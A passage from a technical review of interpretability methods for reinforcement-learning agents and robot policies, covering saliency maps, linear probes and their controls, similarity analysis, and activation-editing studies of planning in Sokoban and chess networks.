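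*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes three things a saliency map might show: a feature's influence on the agent's action, on the return that follows, and on the agent's prediction of that return. This distinction matters for the Amidar score, whose saliency for the agent's choices barely changed even as the reward did.

The fullest recent defence of saliency maps is by Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They accept that maps alone cannot establish what a policy uses. They add up the saliency on each object, track the totals through training, compare agents and check the results against behaviour. In Breakout, the bricks accounted for about 60% of saliency in DQN agents and about 20% in agents trained with PPO or A2C. When the researchers changed the colour of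 the bricks, DQN agents lost nearly all their reward and the others lost almost none. Changing the colour of the wall or the score display had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

Recolouring the bricks changes how the game looks but not where the objects are, whereas another experiment set up new game situations. Beylier and colleagues built versions of Pong with two balls and different rewards, then gave trained agents 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball that had been more salient, even after the two balls swapped colours. This is good evidence that the saliency totals reflected which ball mattered to the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent tracked the ball using a general representation. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that totals for objects can miss relations such as distance and velocity.

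Checking a saliency map fully would require knowing how the system works. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) reimplements the Atari console as a test case, so that researchers can compute gradients through it. Its version reproduces 64 games exactly, down to every pixel and byte of memory. Researchers know how each part of the console works, so they can check whether a method attributes an event on the screen to the right cause. The paper demonstrates this only qualitatively, on the path from the joystick to the screen, and the system being explained is the console, not an agent.

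Similar maps are now common in research on robots that follow written instructions. *WorldGuide* (2026) shows attention weights concentrated on the robot's gripper and its target, and infers "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". The maps alone cannot support that conclusion, which needs a test with altered backgrounds. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) obscure random parts of the camera image and measure how the predicted action changes. They report that robots generalise worse when more of the influential regions lie in the irrelevant background. This links the maps to performance, though the method still alters images instead of the scene.

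*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a more direct test, which keeps the scene fixed and changes the instruction. When the instruction named a different visible object, all the robot policies in the study still mostly went for the original one. Attention from the word for the new target could also stay on the original object. Yet the actions predicted from the networks' intermediate layers changed with the new instruction, so the networks had encoded information that did not control the robots' final actions.

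## Reading variables from a network's activations

The robot policies had encoded a new instruction that did not control their final actions. To find information like this inside a network, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier or regression that reads one variable off the network's activations. Unlike scores and saliency maps, a probe can help show whether a Pong agent that missed the ball had stopped encoding the ball's position or had encoded it and responded wrongly.

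### Training and scoring a probe

To build a probe for the ball's height, a researcher lets the trained agent play and records two things at each step: the activations z of one layer, and the true height ζ from the console's memory. The agent's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then fits a formula, usually a linear one,

φ(z) = w · z + b,

choosing the weights w and the constant b to bring φ(z) as close as possible to ζ. The test uses games that played no part in the fitting. Whole games have to stay on one side of the split, because consecutive frames are almost identical, and a probe that had trained on frame 500 would get frame 501 right too easily.

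For a number such as height, the usual score is R², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For categories, the usual score is accuracy, which needs a baseline. If the ball is in the upper half of the court 80% of the time, a probe that always answers "upper" is 80% accurate. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, therefore measures how much of the remaining distance a probe covers:

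recovery = (accuracy − majority share) / (1 − majority share).

A probe with 90% accuracy in this example has a recovery of 0.5.

The type of probe also matters. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) describes probes of IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate Atari games. In Pong, linear probes read the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. In another game, a linear probe of one of DIAMOND's later layers scored −0.27 for the ball's position, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.91. The layer contained the information in a form that a weighted sum could not extract. Most researchers start with linear probes because a more powerful probe might compute the variable itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the network.

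### A probe that reads what the network ignores

A hypothetical Pong network has a layer of two units. The first unit's activation is p, the height of the opponent's paddle, and the second's is b − p, where b is the height of the ball. The output layer moves the agent's paddle to the height given by the first unit and gives the second unit a weight of zero. In ordinary play the agent does well, because the opponent's paddle follows the ball.

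A researcher now trains a linear probe on games in which the opponent sometimes stands still. The best probe adds the two units' activations, the opponent's paddle height p and the difference b − p, to get the ball's height b, and its R² is 1. If the opponent's paddle freezes at height 40 while the ball is at 90, the activations are 40 and 50. The probe correctly outputs 90, but the agent moves its paddle to 40 and misses. Adding 30 to the second unit raises the probe's output to 120 but does not move the agent's paddle, so the network does not use the ball's position even though the layer contains it.

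A probe trained only on ordinary play could also mislead the researcher by reading the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. With a correlation of 99% between their heights, a probe that read only the paddle's would still have an R² of about 0.98 for the ball's.

### Controls

One control is to train the same type of probe on the raw input. In Pong, a linear probe can find the ball from the pixels alone. If it multiplies the brightness of each pixel between the paddles by the pixel's row number and adds up the results, the total is proportional to the ball's vertical position. A high score on the activations is therefore evidence about the network only if it is clearly higher than the score on the pixels.

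Another control is an untrained network, such as the random filters in Norton's Pong agents. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, used linear probes to predict whether a robot's attempt at a task would succeed, and how soon. On tasks the probes had not been trained on, the best activations from robot-control networks gave an R² of about 0.55. A random projection gave 0.39, and CLIP and DINOv2, vision networks with no training in robot control, gave 0.51. Most of the score was therefore achievable without learned features, and training on robot actions accounted for only a small part of the rest.

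A flexible probe may also simply memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this in language models by giving each word a random label, which the word kept in every sentence. The network cannot have encoded these labels, so only the probe itself can learn them. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real variable − accuracy on the random labels.

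A probe that scores 95% on the real variable and 90% on the random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for identifying parts of speech were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers and more selective.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticises the control task. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, yet it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label, and the task hardly resembles the real one. Studies of agents often use a simpler control, in which the labels are shuffled across all the recorded states.

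*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the variable, but high selectivity does not show that the network uses that variable. The imaginary Pong network would easily pass the shuffled-label test, because a probe with two weights can memorise almost nothing.

A probe can also rely on another variable that correlates with the right answer, such as elapsed time. Zhang, Nie and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of moments from the same task and time step, one with better prospects than the other. Their main probe ranked 94% of the pairs correctly, against 50% with shuffled labels, so neither the task nor elapsed time can explain the result.

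### Variables that the input does not show

In Atari games, most variables researchers probe for are visible on the screen. Allchin avoided this problem with tasks in which no single input reveals the variable. The agent sees a stream of symbols and chooses about half of them, while the environment picks the rest at random. Each symbol changes a hidden state according to fixed rules, and the agent earns a reward only if the final state is one of the accepted ones. In the simplest task, the hidden state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, which the network has to track as the symbols arrive.

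A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, could track the state perfectly when Allchin trained it directly to report the state. The same type of network often failed to track the state when it learned from reward alone. Agents trained with A2C, the policy-gradient method from the Breakout saliency tests, played the even-or-odd task no better than at random, and probes predicted the state from their activations no better than chance. PPO agents did somewhat better on both measures.

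Allchin then tested PPO on 153 new sets of rules. In 103 of them, no symbol leads from two different states to the same one, so an agent that loses track of the state cannot recover by choosing a suitable symbol. The probe failed to find the state in 86 of these 103 cases. Reward was low in most of these failures and rarely high. In these tasks, reward was a fairly good guide to whether the agent represented the state, probably because the design left few shortcuts.

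### Three grades of decodability

"Decodable" can mean several things, and Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, define three grades of evidence:

- **Weak decodability.** A linear probe reads the variable accurately in new data of the same kind as its training data.
- **Strong decodability.** The same probe, without retraining, still gives the right answer after a researcher changes the inputs on which the variable depends.
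- **Steerability.** When a researcher changes the activations so that the probe reads a new value, the network acts as it would if the variable really had that value.

To steer the network from a value ζ to a new value ζ′, the researcher replaces the activations z with

z + (ζ′ − ζ) w / ‖w‖².

Since w · w = ‖w‖², this raises the probe's reading by exactly ζ′ − ζ. It is also the smallest change that does so.

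Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the three tests to π0.5, a robot policy that receives camera images, the robot's joint readings and a written instruction. The variable was the share of time remaining, a measure of task progress that falls from 1 at the start of a successful attempt to 0 at the end.

Progress was weakly decodable. A linear probe on an early layer had an R² of 0.95, and larger probes did far better on the real labels than on shuffled ones. In a comparison on a single task, a probe of the network's activations had an average R² of 0.81 on unfamiliar episodes, while a probe of the raw observations scored about −2,600, which means its predictions were wildly out of range. There were only 50 training episodes, so the gap may reflect overfitting as much as any advantage of the network's activations.

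The early-layer probe failed the test of strong decodability. When the researchers changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the images the same, the probe's output barely changed, so it was probably estimating progress from the images alone. The researchers then trained a new probe on a deeper layer and included examples with swapped instructions, all labelled as having made no progress. The new probe did respond to the instruction, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. Its training data also included the kind of change the test was meant to introduce. Because every swapped example had the same label, a probe that only detected a mismatch between the instruction and the robot's movements could have passed.

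In ten trials with a swapped instruction, the robot reached for the original object every time. The deeper layer carried information about the new instruction, but that information had no visible effect on which object the robot chose.

The researchers could not steer the robot by changing the early layer's activations to indicate that it was 20% further through the task. Probes of later layers did not detect the change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one direction, one layer and one size of change. The direction also came from an early-layer probe, the kind that had failed to respond to the instruction, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a better measure of progress could steer the robot.

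A variable can be useful to an outside observer even if the network doesn't use it. When Zhang and colleagues blurred or blocked the camera, their success probe's reading tended to stall, which they could use to detect trouble. They also used the probe to choose among 16 short action sequences proposed by π0.5. On a plate-pushing task, the robot succeeded in 44% of attempts with this method, 34% with a random choice among the 16, and 27% when it acted as usual. However, the method first tried each sequence in a simulator and favoured those that succeeded or earned reward there, so the gain can't all be attributed to the probe. The gain also doesn't show that the policy itself uses the information, because the researchers' program consulted the probe.

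### A map decoded from a language-model agent

A probe can map a whole scene by reading what each location contains. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, on a task of navigating mazes from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. The model received the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time. The probe took the model's activations and a cell's coordinates, and predicted whether that cell contained a wall, open space, the goal or the agent. Repeating this for every cell produced a map.

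A probe with a hidden layer identified around 70% of cells correctly. In 11 × 11 mazes it identified 76%, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The hidden-layer probe's maps were blurred because it tended to mark several neighbouring cells as the agent or the goal. Even in the largest mazes, though, its best estimate of either position was less than two steps off on average.

Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's moves made sense on the decoded map. A move that leads away from the real goal may be sensible if the model has the goal in the wrong place. They calculated the best moves on each map and found that 82.5% of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the errors came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

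This is a good way to connect a probe to behaviour, because it uses errors in the decoded map to explain the agent's errors, much as Shea uses misrepresentation to explain failure. But the numbers need a baseline, because an agent has only four moves and two are often equally good, so many moves will fit a wrong map by chance. Maps decoded from other mazes would provide that baseline. Overall, the real maze also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did (about 87% versus 82.5%), and moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right in the real maze. The probe had evidently missed some of the information the model used.

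Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model works with several plausible positions for itself and the goal. When they allowed for several candidate positions, the decoded maps explained more of the moves than the real maze did. But some of this improvement is automatic, because each extra position gives a move another chance to count as correct.

The model writes out its reasoning before each move, and this changed what the probes could decode. The map's accuracy fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, while the accuracy of a separate probe for the model's next move rose from 42% to 66% (guessing gives 25%). Probing only after the reasoning would have underestimated what the model had encoded about the maze.

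To test what causes the model's moves, the researchers copied activations from one run into another in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Copying a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 trials, while copying all the layers at once always changed it. The second result is limited evidence because replacing the activations at every layer comes close to giving the model a different maze. Neither result shows that the information in the decoded map, rather than something else in those activations, determined the model's moves.

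### Decodable variables with little effect

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, looked for such a causal link in a small network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by revising its answer repeatedly. The network learned from correct solutions and not from reward. Linear probes could tell with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke the rules for its row, column or box. The researchers then removed the direction w that each probe had found. With ŵ as w scaled to length 1, they replaced z with

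z − (z · ŵ) ŵ,

after which that probe can read nothing. Performance hardly changed, and removing random directions had about the same effect. Erasing the whole of the network's main internal state at every step, by contrast, lowered the share of correctly filled Sudoku cells by 19 points.

The network therefore did not depend on those directions, but it may still have used the information. A network can hold the same variable along several directions, and removing one leaves the others intact. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that removing a single direction does not test necessity. A sensible check is to train a new probe on the altered activations. If the new probe can still read the variable, the experiment has not removed it.

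Activations can also affect a network's answer when a probe reads the relevant variable from them poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts simple shapes. The network divides the picture into patches and keeps a set of activations for each patch at every layer. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from a patch containing a shape with more than 90% accuracy, but changing that patch's activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count much less accurately, but changing the patch's activations could change the answer. When the researchers copied a patch's middle-layer activations from a picture of two shapes into the matching patch of a picture of one, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2, although both patches contained the same shape.

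Probing alone would have pointed to the wrong layers. By the final layers, the network had apparently already collected what it needed from the patches, so the count that could still be read there was no longer needed. These networks are not game-playing agents, but the problem is not specific to counting or Sudoku. Researchers therefore need to change the activations as well as read them, as some have done with agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

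### Comparing states by similarity

A probe looks for a variable that the researcher has chosen in advance. Similarity analysis examines which states produce similar activations. The researcher records a layer's activations in each of n states, subtracts the average, and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u and v are the two sets of activations. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The researcher then takes the pairs that belong together on some hypothesis, such as those that call for the same move, and checks whether they are more alike than pairs in general.

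Similar activations can carry different information. Suppose a layer with two units has activations of (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) in four states. The first two have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a linear probe can tell them apart by reading the second unit. Similarity analysis mainly reflects the differences between states that change the activations most, and it can miss smaller ones that the network also encodes.

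### DQN and PPO in the same maze

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares a DQN agent with a PPO agent using similarity analysis. Both agents learned from images of the same maze, which has six forks between the start and the goal. Their networks were identical except for the output layers, and both learned to solve the maze consistently.

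The researchers grouped pairs of states in two ways. In one grouping, the pairs are symmetric in the environment, which means that relabelling the states and actions turns one state into the other without changing the task. Imagine a 2 × 2 grid with the start at the bottom left and the goal at the top right. The other two corners are symmetric, because moving right from the top left does the same job as moving up from the bottom right. In symbols, a relabelling g has to satisfy

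P(s, a, s′) = P(g·s, g·a, g·s′) and r(s, a) = r(g·s, g·a)

for all states and actions, where P is the probability that action a leads from s to s′ and r is the reward. In the other grouping, the pairs simply share the same best move.

In the maze, 2.4% of all pairs of states were symmetric and 30% shared a best move. Pairs in both groups made up 62% of the symmetric pairs but only 5% of the pairs that shared a best move, so the two groupings were different enough to compare.

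After training, the DQN agent's activations were similar for symmetric states but not for states that merely shared a best move. The PPO agent showed the reverse. Each pattern appeared before the agent's performance peaked. The difference fits what the algorithms learn. DQN estimates values, and symmetric states have equal values because they are equally far from the goal. PPO mainly learns which action to take. The result doesn't establish that DQN detects symmetry itself, since a network that grouped states by value would show much the same pattern in this maze.

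The algorithms also learn from different data. DQN uses a store of old steps, while PPO uses steps its current policy has just taken. To separate the effect of the data source from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with SARSA(n), which estimates values as DQN does but learns from its current policy's steps as PPO does. They trained this agent in a smaller maze and retrained the other two there. The SARSA agent's activations were organised like DQN's, which is good evidence that the objective matters more than the source of the data. But the SARSA agent received extra reward for getting closer to the goal, which may have encouraged it to treat states equally far from the goal alike.

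Agents that perform equally well can have different representations. Both agents solved the maze, so comparing their scores could not have revealed the difference. A finding about what DQN represents in some game therefore may not apply to a PPO agent that plays the game just as well.

The evidence from Atari is weaker. Halvagal and colleagues compared agents' activations on ordinary Pong screens with their activations on vertically flipped copies. The DQN agent's activations were only slightly more similar for these pairs than for random pairs, and the PPO agent's were no more similar.

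They also tested whether the difference affects how well agents learn a new game. They trained agents on Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong for 10 million steps, replaced the output layers and continued training on one of the other games. DQN agents scored higher than agents that started from scratch in five of the six combinations, though one gain was only 0.01 points and most were no larger than the variation in the scores. In the sixth, DQN agents scored much lower on Pong after earlier training on Space Invaders (5.9) than without it (11.8). PPO agents scored higher in one combination and lower in five.

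Halvagal and colleagues point out that Space Invaders has left-right symmetry and Pong has top-bottom symmetry, so what the agent had learned about symmetry may not have applied to the new game. But Breakout also has left-right symmetry, and earlier training on Breakout slightly improved DQN's score in Pong. They describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation, and DQN and PPO differ in many other ways that could affect learning in a new game. They propose a direct test but did not carry it out. It would involve training PPO with an added objective that makes its activations similar for symmetric states and checking whether it transfers better.

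## Changing a network's activations: the Sokoban planner

The most detailed experiments that change an agent's activations, instead of only reading them, use agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban. These experiments are probably the strongest evidence that a deep reinforcement learning agent can learn something general and act on it.

### An agent that does better when it waits

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level impossible to solve. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 board with walls around the edge. A standard collection provides 900,000 levels for training and others for testing.

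The agents use a network design called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers has the same layout as the board and consists of 32 channels, each with one activation per square. The network updates each square's activations from those of the square and its neighbours, using small grids of weights called kernels, which are the same everywhere on the board. It updates all three layers three times before each move, and each round of updates is called a tick. It carries its activations over from one move to the next.

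DRC agents are model-free, meaning they are built without a separate component for predicting what a move will do to the board. MuZero learns such a component and uses it to search through possible moves. DRC agents still outperform MuZero at Sokoban, as Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

The agents also benefit from extra time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's solve rate rises by 4.7% if it receives the opening position ten times before it has to move. An earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it pushes a box. The paper also showed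 that training encourages this habit.

This behaviour suggests that the agent plans before acting. But Bush and colleagues point out that another mechanism could produce the same behaviour in these levels, so they looked inside the network.

### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They guessed that a Sokoban planner would store its plan square by square, and trained linear probes to read two variables for each square:

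- **Agent approach direction:** the direction of the agent's move when it next steps onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each variable has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value for a square depends on what the agent does later in the episode, so the researchers could label the squares only after the episode had finished.

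"Never" is correct for most squares, which makes accuracy misleading. Bush and colleagues therefore calculated an F1 score for each answer,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and averaged the five scores. Precision is the share of the probe's "left" answers, say, that are correct, and recall is the share of the true "left" squares that it finds. If 80% of squares were "never", a probe that always gave that answer would have an average F1 of only about 0.18.

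The probes scored far higher on the network's activations than on the raw board. The raw board is an easy baseline to beat when a probe sees only one square, because a square's contents are little help in predicting which way a box will leave it. But the network's activations at a single square were enough for good predictions, and adding those of the eight surrounding squares barely helped. The network had evidently gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored the result at the relevant square.

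The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes in some levels and backwards from the targets in others, and several could grow at once. Sometimes the network produced a short route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the network evaluating its plans, although the evidence is a set of selected examples. They also found plans forming in unusual levels, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared or disappeared during play.

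To see whether plans improve with more computation, the researchers kept the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' F1 scores rose over these ticks. Since the labels come from the agent's own later moves, the rise shows that the decoded plan increasingly matched those moves. It doesn't by itself show that the plan became a better solution.

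*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) helps to fill this gap with a study of a different network. They trained an agent that passes each Sokoban position through the same block of layers up to 16 times, and compared their probes' predictions with the best solutions found by a search program instead of with the agent's own moves. Accuracy for the next push rose from 50% after one pass to 75% after 16. For the fourth push it rose from 30% to 45%, but for the sixteenth only from 27% to 30%. A probe of the network's input, before any passes, was 27% accurate for the next push and 16% for the sixteenth.

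The extra computation in that network therefore produced better information about the solution, mostly about the next few pushes. But Rusch and colleagues did not change the activations, so their results do not show that the agent used this information.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues did test for use. They designed levels with a short route and a longer one, where the agent normally takes the short route, and tried to make it take the longer one by editing its plan. A linear probe has a vector w for each of its five answers. To make a square's activations g indicate a chosen answer k, they replaced g with

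g + w_k.

In one set of levels, the agent could reach the area with the boxes by a short path or a longer one. The researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short path, and a direction vector to the first square of the longer path. In the other set, the agent could push the last box to its target by a short route or a longer one, and the researchers edited the agent's plan for that box in the same way. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

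| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The contrast is clearest for boxes in the last layer, where the trained vectors succeeded in 80.6% of cases and the random ones in 4.1%. The trained vectors were also far more reliable for the agent's path, but there the results varied greatly between random vectors, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points in the last layer. Some random vectors must have diverted the agent quite often, perhaps because a strong disturbance on the short path is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it.

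The researchers marked only the start of the longer route, and the network had to supply the rest. In the examples they show, the decoded plan changed to follow the longer route after the edit. This is good evidence that the edits changed a plan the agent then carried out, rather than just forcing a single move.

The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they varied less than 200 separate designs would.

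Bush and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the agent from early in its training. The better the probes could read the two variables, the more additional levels the agent solved when given five extra steps to think. This fits the idea that the plans explain the benefit of extra time. But many abilities improve together during training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

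In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung checked these findings by giving teams of AI agents the research question and a trained Sokoban agent, but not the results. Chung had also worked on the original study. On average, the teams rediscovered 8.33 of the study's 11 main findings. They generally found similar variables with probes but had more trouble with interventions, and they did not discover that plans grow from both ends.

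### Channels that store moves and kernels that extend them

Taufeeque and colleagues found evidence of two-way planning in the network's weights. They studied a DRC network trained for two billion steps and inspected all 96 of its channels by hand. In 20 of them, a high activation at a square meant that the agent would push a box from that square in a particular direction. Another 10 predicted the agent's own steps in the same way, and 29 combined several directions. The researchers call these 59 channels path channels. Some mainly predict the next 10 steps, while others predict moves up to about 50 steps ahead, so the network can store two plans for the same square, such as pushing one box down through it now and another to the right later.

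To test whether the agent depends on the path channels, the researchers erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute their activations from a single observation. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 non-path channels. Because there were more path channels, they also tested a random set of 37 path channels. This lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times as much as for the 37 non-path channels.

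Erasing a channel's memory shows that the agent needs that memory, but not what for. The researchers therefore also edited channels to make the agent take a specific action other than the one it was about to take. Edits to the channels that predict box pushes worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the agent's own steps, channel edits worked 53.2% of the time and probe-based edits 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Edits to channels that hold only the next action worked more than 98% of the time, but this is less informative because the output layer gets the action almost directly from some of them.

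The kernels connecting the path channels show how the network builds its plans. A simplified version shows the idea. Let R(x, y) be the activation of a "push right" channel in column x and row y. At each tick, the network computes something like

new R(x, y) = R(x, y) + a · R(x − 1, y) + b · R(x + 1, y),

where a and b are positive weights. The term with a extends a plan forwards from a box. If the agent is going to push a box right from column x − 1, the box will land in column x, and the agent may be able to push it right again. The term with b extends a plan backwards from a target. The real network has nonlinear steps and uses several such kernels. They encode how a push changes a box's position, so they form part of a world model, although nobody built one in.

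Other weights let a plan turn a corner, but they are weaker, so plans tend to continue straight where possible. Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels carry back along the path. This erases the last part of a plan that has reached a dead end and allows an alternative to develop. When the researchers changed the negative activations near a wall to positive ones in one test level, the network's plan ran straight through the wall. Across cases from 512 levels, this kind of change stopped the network from erasing the neighbouring part of the plan 85.1% of the time for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones.

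When two routes compete, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another until only one route remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the two relevant channels left both routes active.

This account also predicts that the network will mistakenly choose a longer route if that route has a head start. Plans grow by only a few squares per tick, so a short route normally connects a box to a target first and suppresses the longer one, but the channels do not seem to record a route's length. To test the prediction, the researchers started the network with two partial plans already in its activations, one for a route of 13 squares and the other for a route of 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

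This is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, because someone who knew only that the agent usually takes short routes would not have expected the error.

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four other independently trained networks with the same design. An automatic method found path channels and similar extension kernels in all of them, and most showed mutual suppression. However, the method recovered the first network's hand-labelled box and agent channels with an F1 of only 73.7%. They also examined only the structure of the four networks and did not repeat the ablations. Still, the results make it unlikely that the path channels were an accident of one training run.

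### Failing on a larger board

The network had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares. Its output layer accepts only that size, so to test it on larger boards the researchers replaced only this layer with a small probe that reads the next action from the last layer's activations. With the probe, the network solved a zigzag level at sizes up to 15 by 15 but failed at larger ones. It solved another level, in which it had to abandon a dead end, at 20 by 20 but failed at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40.

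The reason was visible in the path channels, where a plan's activations faded as it grew longer, so it could not extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. As a made-up example, if each extension multiplied the activation by 0.9, 35% of it would remain after 10 squares but only 1.5% after 40. Increasing the weights by 20% would raise the factor to 1.08, and the activation would no longer fade.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried this on the real network by multiplying the weights that update the path channels and the rest of the hidden state by 1.2, without further training. The network then solved the zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and the level with the dead end at 40 by 40, which has 16 times the area of the training boards. The paper's main text gives the factor for the largest board as 1.4, but its appendix reports that the network solved the level with a factor of 1.2 and that its plan got stuck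 in a loop with 1.4.

Multiplying the weights by a single number can't have taught the network what a wall is or how a box moves. The network must already have had a way of finding routes that could work on the larger board, but the signal was too weak to travel that far. The agent failed at 40 by 40 even though it had not simply memorised patterns from small boards, so failure in a new situation does not prove that an agent lacks a general mechanism.

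The agent could not solve the larger level without the change, so it would be false to say that its planning works on boards of any size. The successful tests also used levels that the researchers had designed, and even the altered network failed on much larger boards. The Amidar agent that stood still when a few segments were already filled in may also have had a useful mechanism that something else disrupted. But nobody has identified such a mechanism, and the possibility alone is not evidence that the agent had one.

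### A game that suits the network

The Sokoban studies come closer than any Atari experiment to establishing all four claims about a representation. Probes and channels show that information about future pushes is present, edits show that the agent uses it, and the memory ablations show that the agent's success depends on it. The larger boards show some, though limited, generality. But several features of Sokoban and the network made these claims unusually easy to demonstrate.

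The network's layout matches the board, so researchers knew where to look for information about each square. The input was also simple. Bush and colleagues gave their agent a list of what each square contained, and Taufeeque and colleagues gave theirs an image with one coloured pixel per square. Neither agent had to learn to recognise objects from many pixels, as an Atari agent must.

Part of the generality also comes from the network's design. The same kernels apply to every square, so a rule learned for extending a plan to the right works everywhere on the board. A network without shared kernels would have to learn to apply the rule everywhere, and might learn many local rules instead. Rusch and colleagues' network is a transformer, which doesn't depend on ConvLSTM layers, but it also has a separate set of activations for each square. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in another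 type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but say it is unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The account of the DRC network is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. They also could not explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes leads it to choose a different plan.

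People may also disagree about whether this is planning. Researchers have often reserved the word for agents that consult an explicit world model, which would exclude DRC agents by definition. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences in some way. A sceptic could accept every experiment and still say that activation spreading from boxes and targets finds paths without evaluating possible futures. Taufeeque and colleagues reply in part that the activations behave somewhat like value estimates, since obstacles lower them, targets raise them and the network chooses the route with the higher activation. But they acknowledge that the activations do not account for the penalty for each step, as true value estimates would.

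This disagreement matters more for claims about planning than for claims about representation. Whatever the process is called, the network stores information about where boxes will go and uses it to choose moves.

### Look-ahead in chess

Chess is a harder test because the opponent's replies also matter. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They switched off the program's search through possible continuations. This version of the network had learned to imitate the results of searches guided by an earlier network, so strictly speaking it was not itself a reinforcement learning agent. It is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

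The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not, reasoning that these were more likely to require looking ahead. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the network's choice but had little effect on the weaker version's. They then used activation patching: they ran the network on the original board while replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the correct move becomes much less likely, the original activations of that square must have contained information that the network needed.

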